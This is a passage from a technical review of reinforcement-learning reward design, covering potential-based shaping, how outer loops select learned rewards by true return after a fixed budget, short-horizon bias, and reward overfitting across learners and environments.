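Because a potential works through the agent's estimates, its effect also depends on where those estimates start. Müller and Kudenko tested this in a 25 × 25 grid with V\* as the potential. Agents whose estimates all started at −1 or at 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Agents whose estimates started at zero learned quickly but performed unsteadily, and those whose estimates started only 0.01 away from zero did better.

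Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at −1. When the agent tries the exit, its estimate for leaving rises to −0.21. Walking to C1 gives a reward of 0, but the agent still values C1 at −1, so its estimate for walking rises only to −0.9. It therefore prefers the exit until random moves take it all the way to G.

If the estimates instead all start high, at 1 for example, taking even a correct move lowers that move's estimate, because the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent then switches to actions it has not yet tried, and may have to try each several times.

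Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1)

The constant adds b to the reward for every move that doesn't end the episode. To cancel the mismatch, they set

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r is the usual true reward per step. In the corridor with Q₀ = −1, this gives b = −0.1 and raises each potential by 1. The exit now has a training reward of −1.21, so trying it lowers its estimate instead of raising it. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the new potential acts as if the agent had started at the true values of S, C1 and C2.

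They tested this in another grid task, with a potential based on distance to the goal. When the only reward was at the goal, agents found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched their starting estimates. When every step had a reward of −1, matching b to those estimates made some runs converge very quickly and others not at all. This choice of b made ending an episode attractive, so some agents kept returning to places where a time limit had stopped them.

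The shift b also affected whether neural-network agents learned the task, even though all these potentials preserve the same optimal policies. In mountain car, with a reward of −1 per step, agents solved the task reliably only when b was 0 or 1, and 1 gave the best results. In cart-pole, agents learned faster with b at or below zero than without a potential, but their performance was close to zero when b was above zero.

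A potential can also discourage steps in the right direction. Suppose it rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a corridor of 200 cells, with γ = 0.99. Each step forward raises the potential by 0.005, but the bonus 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is negative once Φ(s) exceeds about 0.495. An agent whose estimates start at zero therefore receives a penalty for every correct step in the second half of the corridor. Müller and Kudenko address this with potentials that grow exponentially. If the new potential is 32 raised to the power of the original, every rise of more than about 0.003 in the original earns a positive bonus, wherever it occurs.

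### Formal results on speed

The proofs of policy invariance do not show that a potential helps the agent learn. Bahrpeyma describes three results about learning speed or the horizon over which the agent must learn.

The first is from Laud and DeJong (2003), who explain the benefit of shaping through the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. They show that if this horizon is short, learning time is polynomial in the size of a critical region, which may be much smaller than the whole environment. In the corridor, V\* shortens the horizon from three decisions to one.

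In the second, Gupta and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that developed BARFI, added shaped rewards to a method that explores by seeking novelty. They proved that certain kinds of shaping reduce the amount of experience the agent needs. The result applies to those kinds of shaping and does not show how much learning speed a designer would lose by using only potentials.

The third, from Cheng and colleagues (2021), shortens the agent's horizon with a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at the value of each state. The agent trains on

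r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), with a discount factor of λγ

At λ = 1 this is the original problem. At λ = 0 the agent considers only its next reward plus the heuristic's value for the state it reaches. Subtracting h(s) as a potential turns the training reward into r + γh(s′) − h(s), the usual potential-based reward. The only difference is that the learner's discount factor is λγ instead of γ. Cheng and colleagues deliberately break the condition that the learner and the shaping term use the same discount factor, to shorten the horizon.

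The effect of shortening the horizon on the optimal policy depends on the heuristic. With h = V\*, the corridor's optimal policy stays the same at every λ. With h = 0, the method only lowers the discount factor, and the goal stays optimal only if (0.9λ)² exceeds 0.6, which requires λ above 0.86. A shorter horizon makes learning easier but makes the agent's choices depend more on the heuristic. Bahrpeyma places the method in G3 because the proof that it solves the original task requires certain conditions on the horizon and the heuristic.

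### Faster rewards that are not potential-based

A potential can shorten the horizon, but it can't widen the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the second best, because it subtracts the same number from both values. At S in the corridor, going to the goal is worth 0.21 more than leaving, whatever the potentials are. A larger gap makes estimation errors less likely to lead the agent to the wrong action.

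In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) looked for rewards with both a large action gap and a short horizon. The designer has to know the target policy in advance. A linear program then sets a reward between −1 and 1 for each kind of state, maximizing the smallest margin by which the target action is better than any other action in any state.

The margin must also hold at a lower discount factor than the agent's own. A reward's *subjective discount* is the lowest discount factor from which the reward favours the target policy at every value up to the agent's own. It is 0.775 for the corridor's true reward and zero when V\* is the potential.

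They first drew about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava square. Only about 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, made the target policy optimal. A Q-learning agent learned the policy much faster with some of these than with others, and a low subjective discount predicted fast learning well. A random search among potentials would not need to discard any candidates, since all potentials preserve the optimal policy.

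Over 100,000 steps on the same grid, the agent's preferred action matched the target policy 88,364 times with the linear program's reward and 83,666 times with the standard reward, a gain of 5.6%.

They then used a chain of 60 states with the goal at one end and γ = 0.95. Three simple rewards had different action gaps:

| Reward at the goal | Reward for other steps | Action gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0024 |
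| 0 | −1 | 0.0485 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.0509 |

Agents learned much faster with the second and third rewards than with the first, but both can be made from the first by rescaling it and adding a potential. Multiplying the first reward by 20 and giving every state except the goal a potential of 20 produces the second reward, which is 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1 for each ordinary step and 20 − 20 = 0 for reaching the goal. Multiplying the first by 21 and using the same potential produces the third. Rescaling widens the gap, and the potential gives untried actions an advantage, as optimistic starting estimates do.

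Sowerby and colleagues also added rewards for subgoals at every third state. When these rewards rose gradually towards the goal, the agent learned faster than with any of the simple rewards. When they were all equal, it learned more slowly than with the third reward in the table. A carefully chosen set of rewards for every state also worked well, but another set with an action gap close to zero did much worse. The useful subgoal rewards are not potential-based. However, the experiments did not include V\* or any other informative potential, so they do not show whether the agent would have learned more slowly with a good one.

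Devidze did make that comparison in the four-room grid, using an optimization procedure to design rewards that did not have to be potential-based. Every policy that was optimal for the new reward also had to be optimal for the true reward, but the reverse was not required. Within that limit, the rewards were designed to make wrong actions look bad over planning horizons from 1 to 32 steps.

| Training reward | Episodes to 75% of best return | Episodes to 95% |
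|---|---|---|
| True reward | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| V\* as the potential | 5 | 15 |
| Designed reward, all states | 48 | 90 |
| Designed reward, goal and five other states | 280 | 822 |
| Designed reward, goal and three other states | 474 | 1,514 |

Learning was fastest with the potential, although the other designed rewards also used the optimal values. The designed reward for all states scored the same as the potential on Devidze's measure of informativeness, so that measure does not fully predict learning speed. Devidze looked beyond potentials to make the reward easier for people to interpret, since a reward on only a few states is simpler than one that varies across all 49.

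### Learning the potential

A designer who doesn't know V\* can approximate it. In another experiment, Devidze divided a line into coarse segments, solved this simplified task and used its values as the potential for an agent that saw the line in finer detail. The agent had to pick up a key before going to the goal. It learned much faster with this potential, while an agent with only the true reward failed to learn the task. Errors in the simplified values could slow learning but could not change the optimal policies.

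Other methods learn the potential while the agent trains. Bahrpeyma describes one that computes it from the values of groups of states, and another, called bootstrapped shaping, that uses the agent's current value estimates. Bootstrapped shaping can reinforce the agent's existing estimates. If the agent has found only the exit, its values are 0.6 at S and 0.54 at C1. With those as potentials, taking the exit gives a shaped reward of 0 and walking to C1 gives −0.114. Going to the goal remains optimal, but the potential doesn't lead the agent there.

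An outer loop could instead choose the potential by the true return it produces. Six methods in Bahrpeyma's count select an added reward by performance, and none has been proved to keep the exact optimum. One of them learns weights for a designer's bonus. Even if the original bonus is potential-based, this can remove the guarantee, because the bonuses no longer cancel if the weight varies from state to state.

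Bahrpeyma suggests that the gap exists because an outer loop that measures return does not favor potential-based rewards unless the designer requires them. Differentiating through a basic policy-gradient update also gives the outer loop no signal for improving a potential, but scoring complete training runs, as Eureka does, avoids this problem. A Eureka-style search could have the language model write Φ instead of the whole reward, and a fixed program could then add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the true reward. Every candidate would preserve the optimal policy, so the search would only have to find the potential that makes learning fastest.

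Zou and colleagues (2019), whose method is not in Bahrpeyma's table, learn a potential across a set of related tasks so that an agent can start a new task with a useful one. This resembles an outer loop that searches only among potentials, but their outer loop appears to train the potential to match the tasks' optimal values, not to select it by the true return of trained agents. If so, their method keeps the optimal policy but is not a counterexample to Bahrpeyma's observation.

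### The same information as a bonus and as a potential

The speed lost by allowing only potentials is easiest to judge when agents with and without the restriction receive the same information, as in one of Devidze's experiments. A designer picked five states in the grid with four rooms, including the four doorways, and gave 1 for the best action in each and −1 for any other. An agent could earn the 1 repeatedly by going back and forth through a doorway, which was worth about as much as reaching the goal. Agents with this reward never reached 75% of the best true return. Devidze then computed the optimal values of the same faulty reward and used them as a potential, and agents reached 95% of the best true return after 146 episodes.

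*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) reports a larger comparison. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, compared pairs of images of a simulated robot at work and chose the one that showed the task closer to completion. A second network learned a score from these choices. One group of agents received the true reward plus this score. For the other group, the researchers used the score as a potential, limiting it to between 0 and 0.9 and setting it to zero in terminal states. They ran each method five times per task.

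| Task | Accuracy of the model's choices | Score added directly, compared with score as a potential |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 55% | Similar |
| Open a microwave | 75% | Similar |
| Press a button | 59% | Worse |
| Turn on a burner | 70% | Worse |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | Worse |

Always choosing the same image in each pair would have been right 49.5% of the time. In all five tasks, the potential led to faster learning than the true reward alone. For the button, it did better than a reward people had designed using information unavailable to the agent. In two further tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the model did no better than guessing. The potential helped only slightly in those two, and agents did much better with the human-designed reward.

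The researchers also replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy in the door task, with 20 runs at each accuracy level. Learning was clearly faster at 60% accuracy and above. When every label was wrong, agents started out worse than agents with the true reward alone but later overtook them. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential may improve exploration. Part of the benefit may also come from the potential's average level, which affects learning as a shift does.

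Bahrpeyma lists this method's guarantee as claimed but not independently verified. The method does recompute stored rewards after each update of the potential, which is safe if it uses the new potential for the states both before and after each move.

No study has given a general figure for the speed lost by allowing only potentials. Adding the bonus directly worked better than GRM in Montezuma's Revenge and better than a potential in BARFI's mountain car test. The potential did better in the grid with four rooms and in three of the robot tasks. In these cases, the unrestricted reward could lead agents away from the task, so agents reached a higher true return in the same training time when only potentials were allowed.

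## Whether scoring by true return after a fixed budget protects the intended behaviour

In three of the five robot tasks, agents did worse when the researchers added the vision-language model's score directly than when they used it as a potential. An outer loop that trained both agents and compared their true returns would have selected the potential in those tasks, without relying on any theorem. If scoring filters out rewards that produce unintended behaviour, a designer may not need to restrict the form of the reward.

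Gupta and colleagues make this argument for BARFI, whose outer loop they describe as a safeguard against misaligned bonuses.

### What the score guarantees

The argument has four premises:

- *True return as the score*: the outer loop scores each candidate reward by the learner's expected true return after a budget B.
- *True reward included*: the true reward is one of the candidates.
- *Successful search*: the outer loop finds the candidate with the highest score.
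- *Use as scored*: the designer uses the learner exactly as the outer loop scored it, with the same algorithm, environments and budget.

Let J_B(r) be the expected true return of a learner that has trained on reward r for budget B. Let R be the true reward and r_B the candidate with the highest J_B. Then

J_B(r_B) ≥ J_B(R)

because R was one of the candidates. This is the guarantee that Sorg described for the optimal reward problem, applied to a single budget.

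The inequality applies only to the budget B. It does not imply that the optimal policies under r_B are the intended ones, because the learner may be far from those optimal policies when training stops. After a budget of 2B, a learner trained on r_B may do worse than one trained on the true reward, and worse than it did at B.

A long enough budget removes part of this problem. Suppose there are finitely many candidate rewards, and the learner's expected true return converges to a limit under each one. Beyond a certain budget, the outer loop will always select a reward with the highest limit. If the learner would eventually solve the task with the true reward, the highest limit is the optimal true return, so the selected reward also leads to it. Gupta and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the learner converges to a fixed policy under every reward. However, the designer does not know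 in advance how large the budget must be, and could often use a budget that large to train on the true reward instead.

### A search in which the score worked

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) ran a search that rejected misaligned rewards, as intended. A Q-learning agent ran for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It was scored by the number of steps on which it was not hungry, and it could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a value to every combination of hunger and thirst.

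The best reward gave a hungry agent 0.04 less when it was thirsty than when it was not. Only a narrow range of penalties for thirst did better than the best version of the true reward, which ignores thirst. Some rewards made avoiding thirst so valuable that the agent was thirsty far less often but ate less, and these scored badly. The outer loop could reject them because they reduced eating within the 75,000 steps, but it would not have detected a fault that appeared later.

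### Where practice departs from the premises

Some outer loops score rewards on more than true return. BARFI, for example, subtracts a penalty of λ times the learner's discount factor. It may therefore select a reward with a lower true return if the learner can use a lower discount factor with it. Since discount factors lie between 0 and 1, the loss in true return is at most λ, provided the other premises hold.

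Sorg and colleagues assume that the candidates include the true reward, but a search over reward programs may never try it. The designer can fix this by scoring the true reward alongside the other candidates.

The requirement to use the learner as it was scored is harder to meet when the reward changes during training. In BARFI, each policy starts from the previous one, so the final score reflects a series of rewards. A new agent that receives only the last reward has not had the same training. Bahrpeyma also describes the relationship between the reward's adaptation speed and the learner's stability as unresolved.

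### Noisy scores and many candidates

The outer loop has only estimates of J_B, so a candidate may rank first only because of estimation error. If every estimate is within e of the correct value, the selected reward's J_B can be lower than the true reward's by up to 2e. The gap can reach 2e when the selected reward's estimate is e too high and the true reward's estimate is e too low.

Suppose a candidate leads the corridor agent to G in half of all runs and earns nothing in the others. Its expected return is 0.405, but a single run scores either 0.81 or 0. If another reward reliably earns 0.6 from the exit, an outer loop that averages five runs will prefer the erratic candidate whenever four or more runs reach G. The risk grows with the number of such candidates, here 16, which is also the number of programs in each of Eureka's rounds:

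| Runs per candidate | Chance that one erratic candidate scores above 0.6 | Chance that at least one of 16 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 19% | 96% |
| 20 | 2% | 28% |
| 100 | below 0.0001% | below 0.001% |

With five runs per reward, the search will almost certainly select a reward that earns 0.405 on average and give it a score of at least 0.648. The designer can detect this by testing the selected reward and the true reward in fresh runs, and can return to the true reward if the selected one no longer does better.

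Luck in choosing among the rewards probably does not explain the differences in the food and water experiment. The researchers report p-values below 0.00001, and multiplying that limit by the 3,240 candidates still gives only about 0.03. But they also scored each reward at its best combination of learning rate and exploration rate, which this calculation does not account for.

Noise can also bias the gradient in gradient-based outer loops. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) considers an outer loop that adjusts policies so that they adapt well to new tasks. The loop computes its gradient at the policy produced by a noisy inner update, and the average gradient over many such policies generally differs from the gradient at their average. By an informal argument in the paper, this bias is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of samples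 in the inner update. Averaging over more outer updates would not remove it.

That error is relative to a noise-free inner update. A designer who will use a noisy learner needs to know its average return with the noise included, and complete training runs measure this directly.

### An exit bonus that wins at 20 episodes

Even when scores are exact, the budget can affect which reward is chosen. The learning curves in this example and the next are assumed, not measured.

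Suppose the budget is 20 episodes. With the bonus of 0.3 on the exit, the agent learns to leave in every run and scores 0.6. With the true reward, it learns to leave in nine runs out of ten and otherwise earns nothing, so it scores 0.54. A third candidate reward guides the agent along the corridor, perhaps with a potential. The agent reaches G in half of the runs and is still wandering at the time limit in the rest, so it scores 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405.

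The outer loop selects the exit bonus, which scores higher than the true reward, as the guarantee requires, but makes leaving optimal. If the guide is potential-based, the outer loop has rejected a reward that preserves the intended optimal policy. It would select the guide only if 0.81p > 0.6, where p is the success rate under the guide, which means reaching the goal in more than 74% of runs.

Suppose the guide's success rate rises to 70% after 40 episodes, 80% after 60 and 95% after 100:

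| Budget in episodes | True reward | Exit bonus | Guide | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.405 | exit bonus |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.567 | exit bonus or true reward |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.648 | guide |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.770 | guide |

For a designer who needs one agent after 20 episodes, the exit bonus is the better choice on average. But if the designer trains two agents and keeps the better one, at least one of them reaches G 75% of the time with the guide, for an expected return of 0.6075, slightly more than the exit bonus gives. The outer loop should then score pairs of runs, because that is how the designer will use the learner.

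### A loop that appears after the budget

A score can also overrate a reward. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 0.5 for entering C1 and learns the direct route to G within 20 episodes. It has hardly tried moving backwards, so its estimates for those moves are still zero. An agent trained on the true reward has found only the exit. With a budget of 100 episodes, the bonus scores 0.81 and the true reward 0.6, so the outer loop selects the bonus.

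The agent will eventually discover that it can earn more by going back and forth. Suppose it takes a random action on a tenth of its steps and has a step size of 0.1. Its estimate for going from C1 to C2 is 0.9. Stepping back from C1 leads to S, where walking forward again is worth 1.31, so the estimate for stepping back moves towards 0.9 × 1.31 = 1.18. After k tries it is

1.18 × (1 − 0.9^k)

which first exceeds 0.9 at k = 14. Stepping back from C2 also needs 14 tries before it looks better than going on to G. The agent tries each of these moves about once in 20 visits, so on average it takes roughly 240 more episodes for one of them to become its preferred move. From then on, it mostly goes back and forth.

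At about episode 260, the agent's true return, measured without random actions, therefore falls from 0.81 to zero. Scoring after 100 episodes misses this drop, whereas scoring after 1,000 would have led the outer loop to reject the bonus. The guarantee holds and the loop does no harm if the designer stops training at 100 episodes, but if training continues, the agent does worse than it would have with the true reward.

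In a real search, the best reward for Sorg's agent that could eat worms or fish depended on the budget in a similar way.

### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied outer loops that choose a learning rate, the size of the steps by which a neural network changes its parameters to reduce its errors. They found that scoring after a short run favours learning rates that are too small for a long one, and called this *short-horizon bias*.

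They explain the cause with a loss shaped like a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. In one direction, let θ be the distance from the bottom, h the steepness, σ² the variance of the noise and α the learning rate. In the version without momentum, one step changes the average squared distance to

(1 − αh)² E[θ²] + α²h²σ²

The first part shrinks as the learner moves towards the minimum, and the second part is error added by the noise. In a steep direction with h = 1 and σ² = 1, noise keeps the average squared distance from the minimum at 1 when α = 1, but at about 0.05 when α = 0.1. A small learning rate therefore soon reduces the loss in steep directions.

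In a shallow direction with h = 0.01, the small learning rate slows progress a lot. Without noise, 61% of the original squared distance remains after 250 steps at α = 0.1, compared with 0.7% at α = 1. It is better to keep the learning rate high until the learner has made progress in the shallow directions, and then reduce it to remove the noise in the steep ones. An outer loop that optimizes only one step ahead reduces the rate too soon.

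Wu and colleagues compared learning rate and momentum schedules on a loss with 1,000 directions. A schedule optimized for the result at step 250 reached a loss of 4.25, while one that chose the best settings for each next step reached 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached by the best fixed settings. Without noise, the one-step schedule matched the long-run schedule. Optimizing one step ahead is also optimal if all directions have the same steepness and noise and the learner does not use momentum. The bias therefore requires both noise and uneven steepness, which are usually present when training neural networks.

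They then trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, choosing its learning-rate schedule by the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The schedules chosen at short budgets did better at first, but those chosen at longer budgets overtook them. After 20,000 steps, the schedule chosen at 100 steps led to a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule chosen at 20,000.

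A better search does not correct this bias. In early tests, Wu and colleagues sometimes found that a poor search got stuck at settings that happened to work well in the long run. They warn that improving the search could make the final network worse. The same could happen with rewards, because a more thorough search is more likely to find a reward that does well within the budget but fails later.

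A reward can also change which policy is optimal, whereas a learning rate changes how fast the network reduces its loss but not which parameters give the lowest loss. If the reward does change the optimal policy, further training may strengthen the wrong behaviour instead of gradually correcting it.

*SwiftGS* (2026), a paper on reconstructing surfaces from satellite images, bounds the error in the outer gradient when the inner loop stops early, after S steps. The analysis makes the strong assumptions that the inner loss has a single lowest point and that every step reduces the distance to it by at least a fixed fraction. If each step removes 10% of the distance, 22 more steps reduce the bound to about a tenth of its value. The bound does not apply to the corridor agent that has found only the exit, because that agent does not approach the goal steadily.

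### Update rules that depend on the budget

An outer loop can also learn different behaviour for different budgets. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) learned an agent's policy-update rule rather than its reward. They gave the rule two extra inputs, n/N and log N, where n is the number of steps the agent has taken and N is its total budget.

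The rule was learned on small grid worlds with different budgets and tested on others. At every budget, it gave a higher final return than a similar rule without the extra inputs. In a task with sparse rewards, it reached its best performance in an eighth of the training steps. Adding a standard learning-rate schedule to the older rule made no significant difference.

Agents with long budgets usually did worse at a given step than agents with short budgets, but ended with higher returns. They also kept their actions random for longer. An outer loop that compared the two groups when the shorter budget ran out would therefore select the agents that would soon fall behind.

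The search method also mattered. Jackson and colleagues used evolution strategies, which made random changes to the rule, trained agents for their whole budget and favoured changes that led to a higher final return. To reduce noise, they tested each change and its opposite on the same task. When they instead differentiated through a short stretch of updates, the learned rule produced lower returns at every budget and did not adapt consistently to the budget's length.

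A second rule, learned on one simplified video game, encouraged random actions early in training and discouraged them at the end. In tests of only three runs each, it did better than a standard algorithm on a wide range of other tasks, though it often overtook that algorithm only near the end of training.

A reward could use the same inputs, for example to encourage exploration early and fade as n approaches N. This would help if the designer knows the budget. But such a reward has not been optimized for what happens after step N, so the designer would still have to test it with longer training.

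### Longer and more varied budgets

The simplest remedy is to make the scoring budget at least as long as the agent will ever train. In the corridor, 60 episodes are enough for the guide to win, but the loop takes about 260 to appear. The necessary length also depends on the learner. If the agent takes random actions on only 1% of its steps, it tries moving backwards a tenth as often, and the loop takes about ten times as long to appear.

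A designer who cannot run every candidate for long can select at a short budget and test only the winner for longer. Sorg and colleagues did this with the bird's rewards. A longer test can show that the selected reward fails later, but it cannot recover a better candidate that the search already rejected.

Varying the budget is another option. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes two common ways to do this when learning training algorithms. One draws budgets at random on a logarithmic scale, so a budget between 100 and 200 steps is as likely as one between 1,000 and 2,000. The other starts with short budgets and lengthens them as the outer loop proceeds.

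The result then depends on how the outer loop combines the scores. Averaged over the four budgets in the table, the guide scores 0.597 and the exit bonus 0.6, so the outer loop still selects the exit bonus. If it instead used each reward's lowest score across the budgets, it would reject the bonus that leads to the loop, provided one of the budgets is long enough, but it would also reject the guide for its slow start.

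The method in this 2026 paper also reduces the computation that long budgets require. It estimates the outer gradient from short segments of training without introducing a bias towards short runs, although it optimizes a slightly smoothed version of the original objective.

### Scoring the whole learning curve

An outer loop can add up the true return from every episode instead of scoring only the final policy. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) does this for a learned reward by following the learner through several policy updates and using a learned estimate of the true return over the learner's lifetime. The paper notes that the outer loop could use the final episode's return instead, depending on what the designer wants from a reward.

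Scoring the whole curve makes sense if mistakes during training matter, as they do for a robot that learns while working. It is less suitable if only the final policy matters. With the bonus of 0.5 on C1, the agent earns nothing for 20 episodes, 0.81 per episode for the next 240 and nothing after that. At a budget of 300 episodes, the average over the curve is 0.648, which beats the 0.6 from the exit, even though the final policy earns zero. Scoring the whole curve would also penalize the agents in Jackson and colleagues' experiment that gave up early return for higher return later.

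### Finishing on the true reward

The designer can instead leave the score unchanged and train the agent on the learned reward first, then on the true reward. The outer loop should score the agent after both phases, because that is the agent the designer will use.

In the corridor, suppose the agent trains for 20 episodes with the guide and 20 with the true reward. Half of the agents have found G by the end of the first phase and keep going there. Suppose the other half do as well in the second phase as agents that start with the true reward, and earn 0.54 on average. The score is

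0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.675

This score is higher than both the guide's score when used for all 40 episodes and the 0.6 from the exit bonus. The agents that did not find the goal now have time to learn the exit, so they no longer cause the outer loop to reject the guide.

The final phase also helps with the loop. If the bonus on C1 ends at episode 100, the agent has no reason to start going back and forth. If it ends after the agent has learned the loop, the agent unlearns the loop and goes to G again. The final phase does much less for an agent trained with the exit bonus, because that agent still has to find the goal, as it does with annealing.

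The final phase lowers the true return of a learner that always needs its bonus, like the bird without a memory, and a score taken afterwards will show the loss. If the outer loop can choose how long this phase lasts, it may cut the phase to zero for such a learner, which is appropriate, but it may also do so for an ordinary learner whose budget is too short to reveal a loop. A designer who wants protection against late failures therefore has to set a minimum length, even if this lowers the score.

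## How a learned reward can fit one learner or one environment

A longer budget or a final phase on the true reward protects against faults that appear late in training, but the outer loop may still have tested its rewards with only one learner in one environment. *Reward overfitting* occurs when a reward produces a high true return with the learner and environment used to select it, but a lower return when either changes.

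A poor learner does badly with any reward, so a drop in return is not enough to prove overfitting. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, therefore define it by comparing two rewards. They call an algorithm, its settings and an environment a learning context. Let J(r, D) be the average true return that reward r produces across a set of contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a small set D₁, taken from a wider set D, if there is another reward r₂ such that

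J(r₁, D₁) > J(r₂, D₁) and J(r₁, D) < J(r₂, D)

Whether a reward is overfit therefore depends on the range of learners and environments the designer will use it with. A designer who will only ever use one learner in one environment doesn't need to worry about overfitting to them.

A reward can keep the intended optimal policies and still be overfit to one kind of learner. Using V\* as a potential never changes the optimal policies, but in Müller and Kudenko's grid it worked only for agents whose initial estimates were close to zero. If some other reward worked moderately well for all their agents, V\* would be overfit to the agents that start near zero. By contrast, a bonus of 0.3 on the corridor's exit makes the wrong policy optimal, but the reward's score hardly depends on the learner, because nearly every learner soon finds the exit and earns 0.6.

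### The same rewards under different learners

Booth and colleagues used a version of the food and water task from Singh, Lewis and Barto, in which the agent cannot eat while thirsty. After eating, the agent is not hungry for one step. At each step it has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the true return is again the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

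Each candidate reward consists of four numbers, for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded rewards that obviously make it best to stay at the water, which left 5,196 candidates. They trained a Q-learning agent on each candidate ten times, for 2,000 episodes each time, and scored the candidate by the total true reward earned during training. The score therefore depends on learning speed as well as on the final policy.

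They then changed the discount factor or the step size and ranked the rewards again. In a smaller experiment, they compared Q-learning with three neural-network learners: DDQN, a form of Q-learning, and A2C and PPO, which are policy-gradient methods. That experiment used 107 human-written rewards and 5,000 episodes per run.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they order every pair of rewards the same way, −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree.

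| Rewards | Conditions compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | step sizes 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |

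Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means the two rankings agree on between 53% and 54% of pairs, barely more than chance. Even the rankings from PPO and A2C, two similar algorithms, agree on only about 62%. Some of the disagreement could be noise, because each score averages only ten runs. Ranking the same rewards twice under identical settings would help measure that noise.

The largest differences remained when Booth and colleagues tested them again with 1,000 runs each, so noise does not explain them. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged a score of about 94,300 at γ = 0.8 and 12,600 at γ = 0.99. Its optimal policy is correct at both discount factors. One meal in ten leaves the agent thirsty, whatever its policy, so each meal raises the expected reward by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. All other steps give −1, and every episode has the same length, so the reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward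 does.

A likely cause of the low score is how far the agent's value estimates must fall. If nearly every step gives −1, the true values are close to −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99. An agent whose estimates start at zero prefers untried actions until all its estimates have fallen most of the way to that level. This takes roughly 20 times as many updates at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.8, so 2,000 episodes may not be enough.

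A reward that was among the best under one setting usually did worse under another than the reward selected there. This was statistically significant in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two exceptions both involve [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the true reward multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05:

| Setting | Best reward in the ten-run search | Its average score | Score of [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
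| γ = 0.99, step size 0.05 | [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,100 | 98,100 |
| γ = 0.8, step size 0.05 | [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 87,700 | 107,300 |
| γ = 0.5, step size 0.05 | [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 98,700 | 100,700 |
| γ = 0.99, step size 0.25 | [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 76,700 | 53,800 |

The scores are averages over 1,000 runs. At γ = 0.8, the search ranked another reward above the rescaled true reward, but that reward scored almost 20,000 less in the longer test, so its apparent win was partly luck. The rescaled true reward worked well at all three discount factors but lost by a wide margin at the larger step size, so a reward that ranks every policy correctly can still suit some learners better than others.

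Changing the algorithm could matter even more. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C, in 30 runs each. The true reward was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C.

### Rewards that experts chose by trial and error

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task within an hour. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. Each participant could train agents, watch them and revise the reward before submitting a final choice. Twelve participants used a 6 × 6 grid and the others a 4 × 4 grid.

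The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to as much eating as the true reward did. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 did.

One of the failed reward functions was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], for a 4 × 4 grid. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects about 0.5 per step. In the easiest layout, the food is three steps away, and an agent that sets out after drinking has a 73% chance of arriving without being thirsty. In the hardest layout, the food is nine steps away and the chance is 39%, so staying at the water becomes optimal. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts rated how good each situation was by itself, without considering how rewards add up over time, and they trace many such errors to this habit.

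The researchers also looked for overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layout. They retrained agents on every reward each expert had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. For 15 of the 22 experts (68%), a rejected reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 with at least one of the three algorithms. One expert rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

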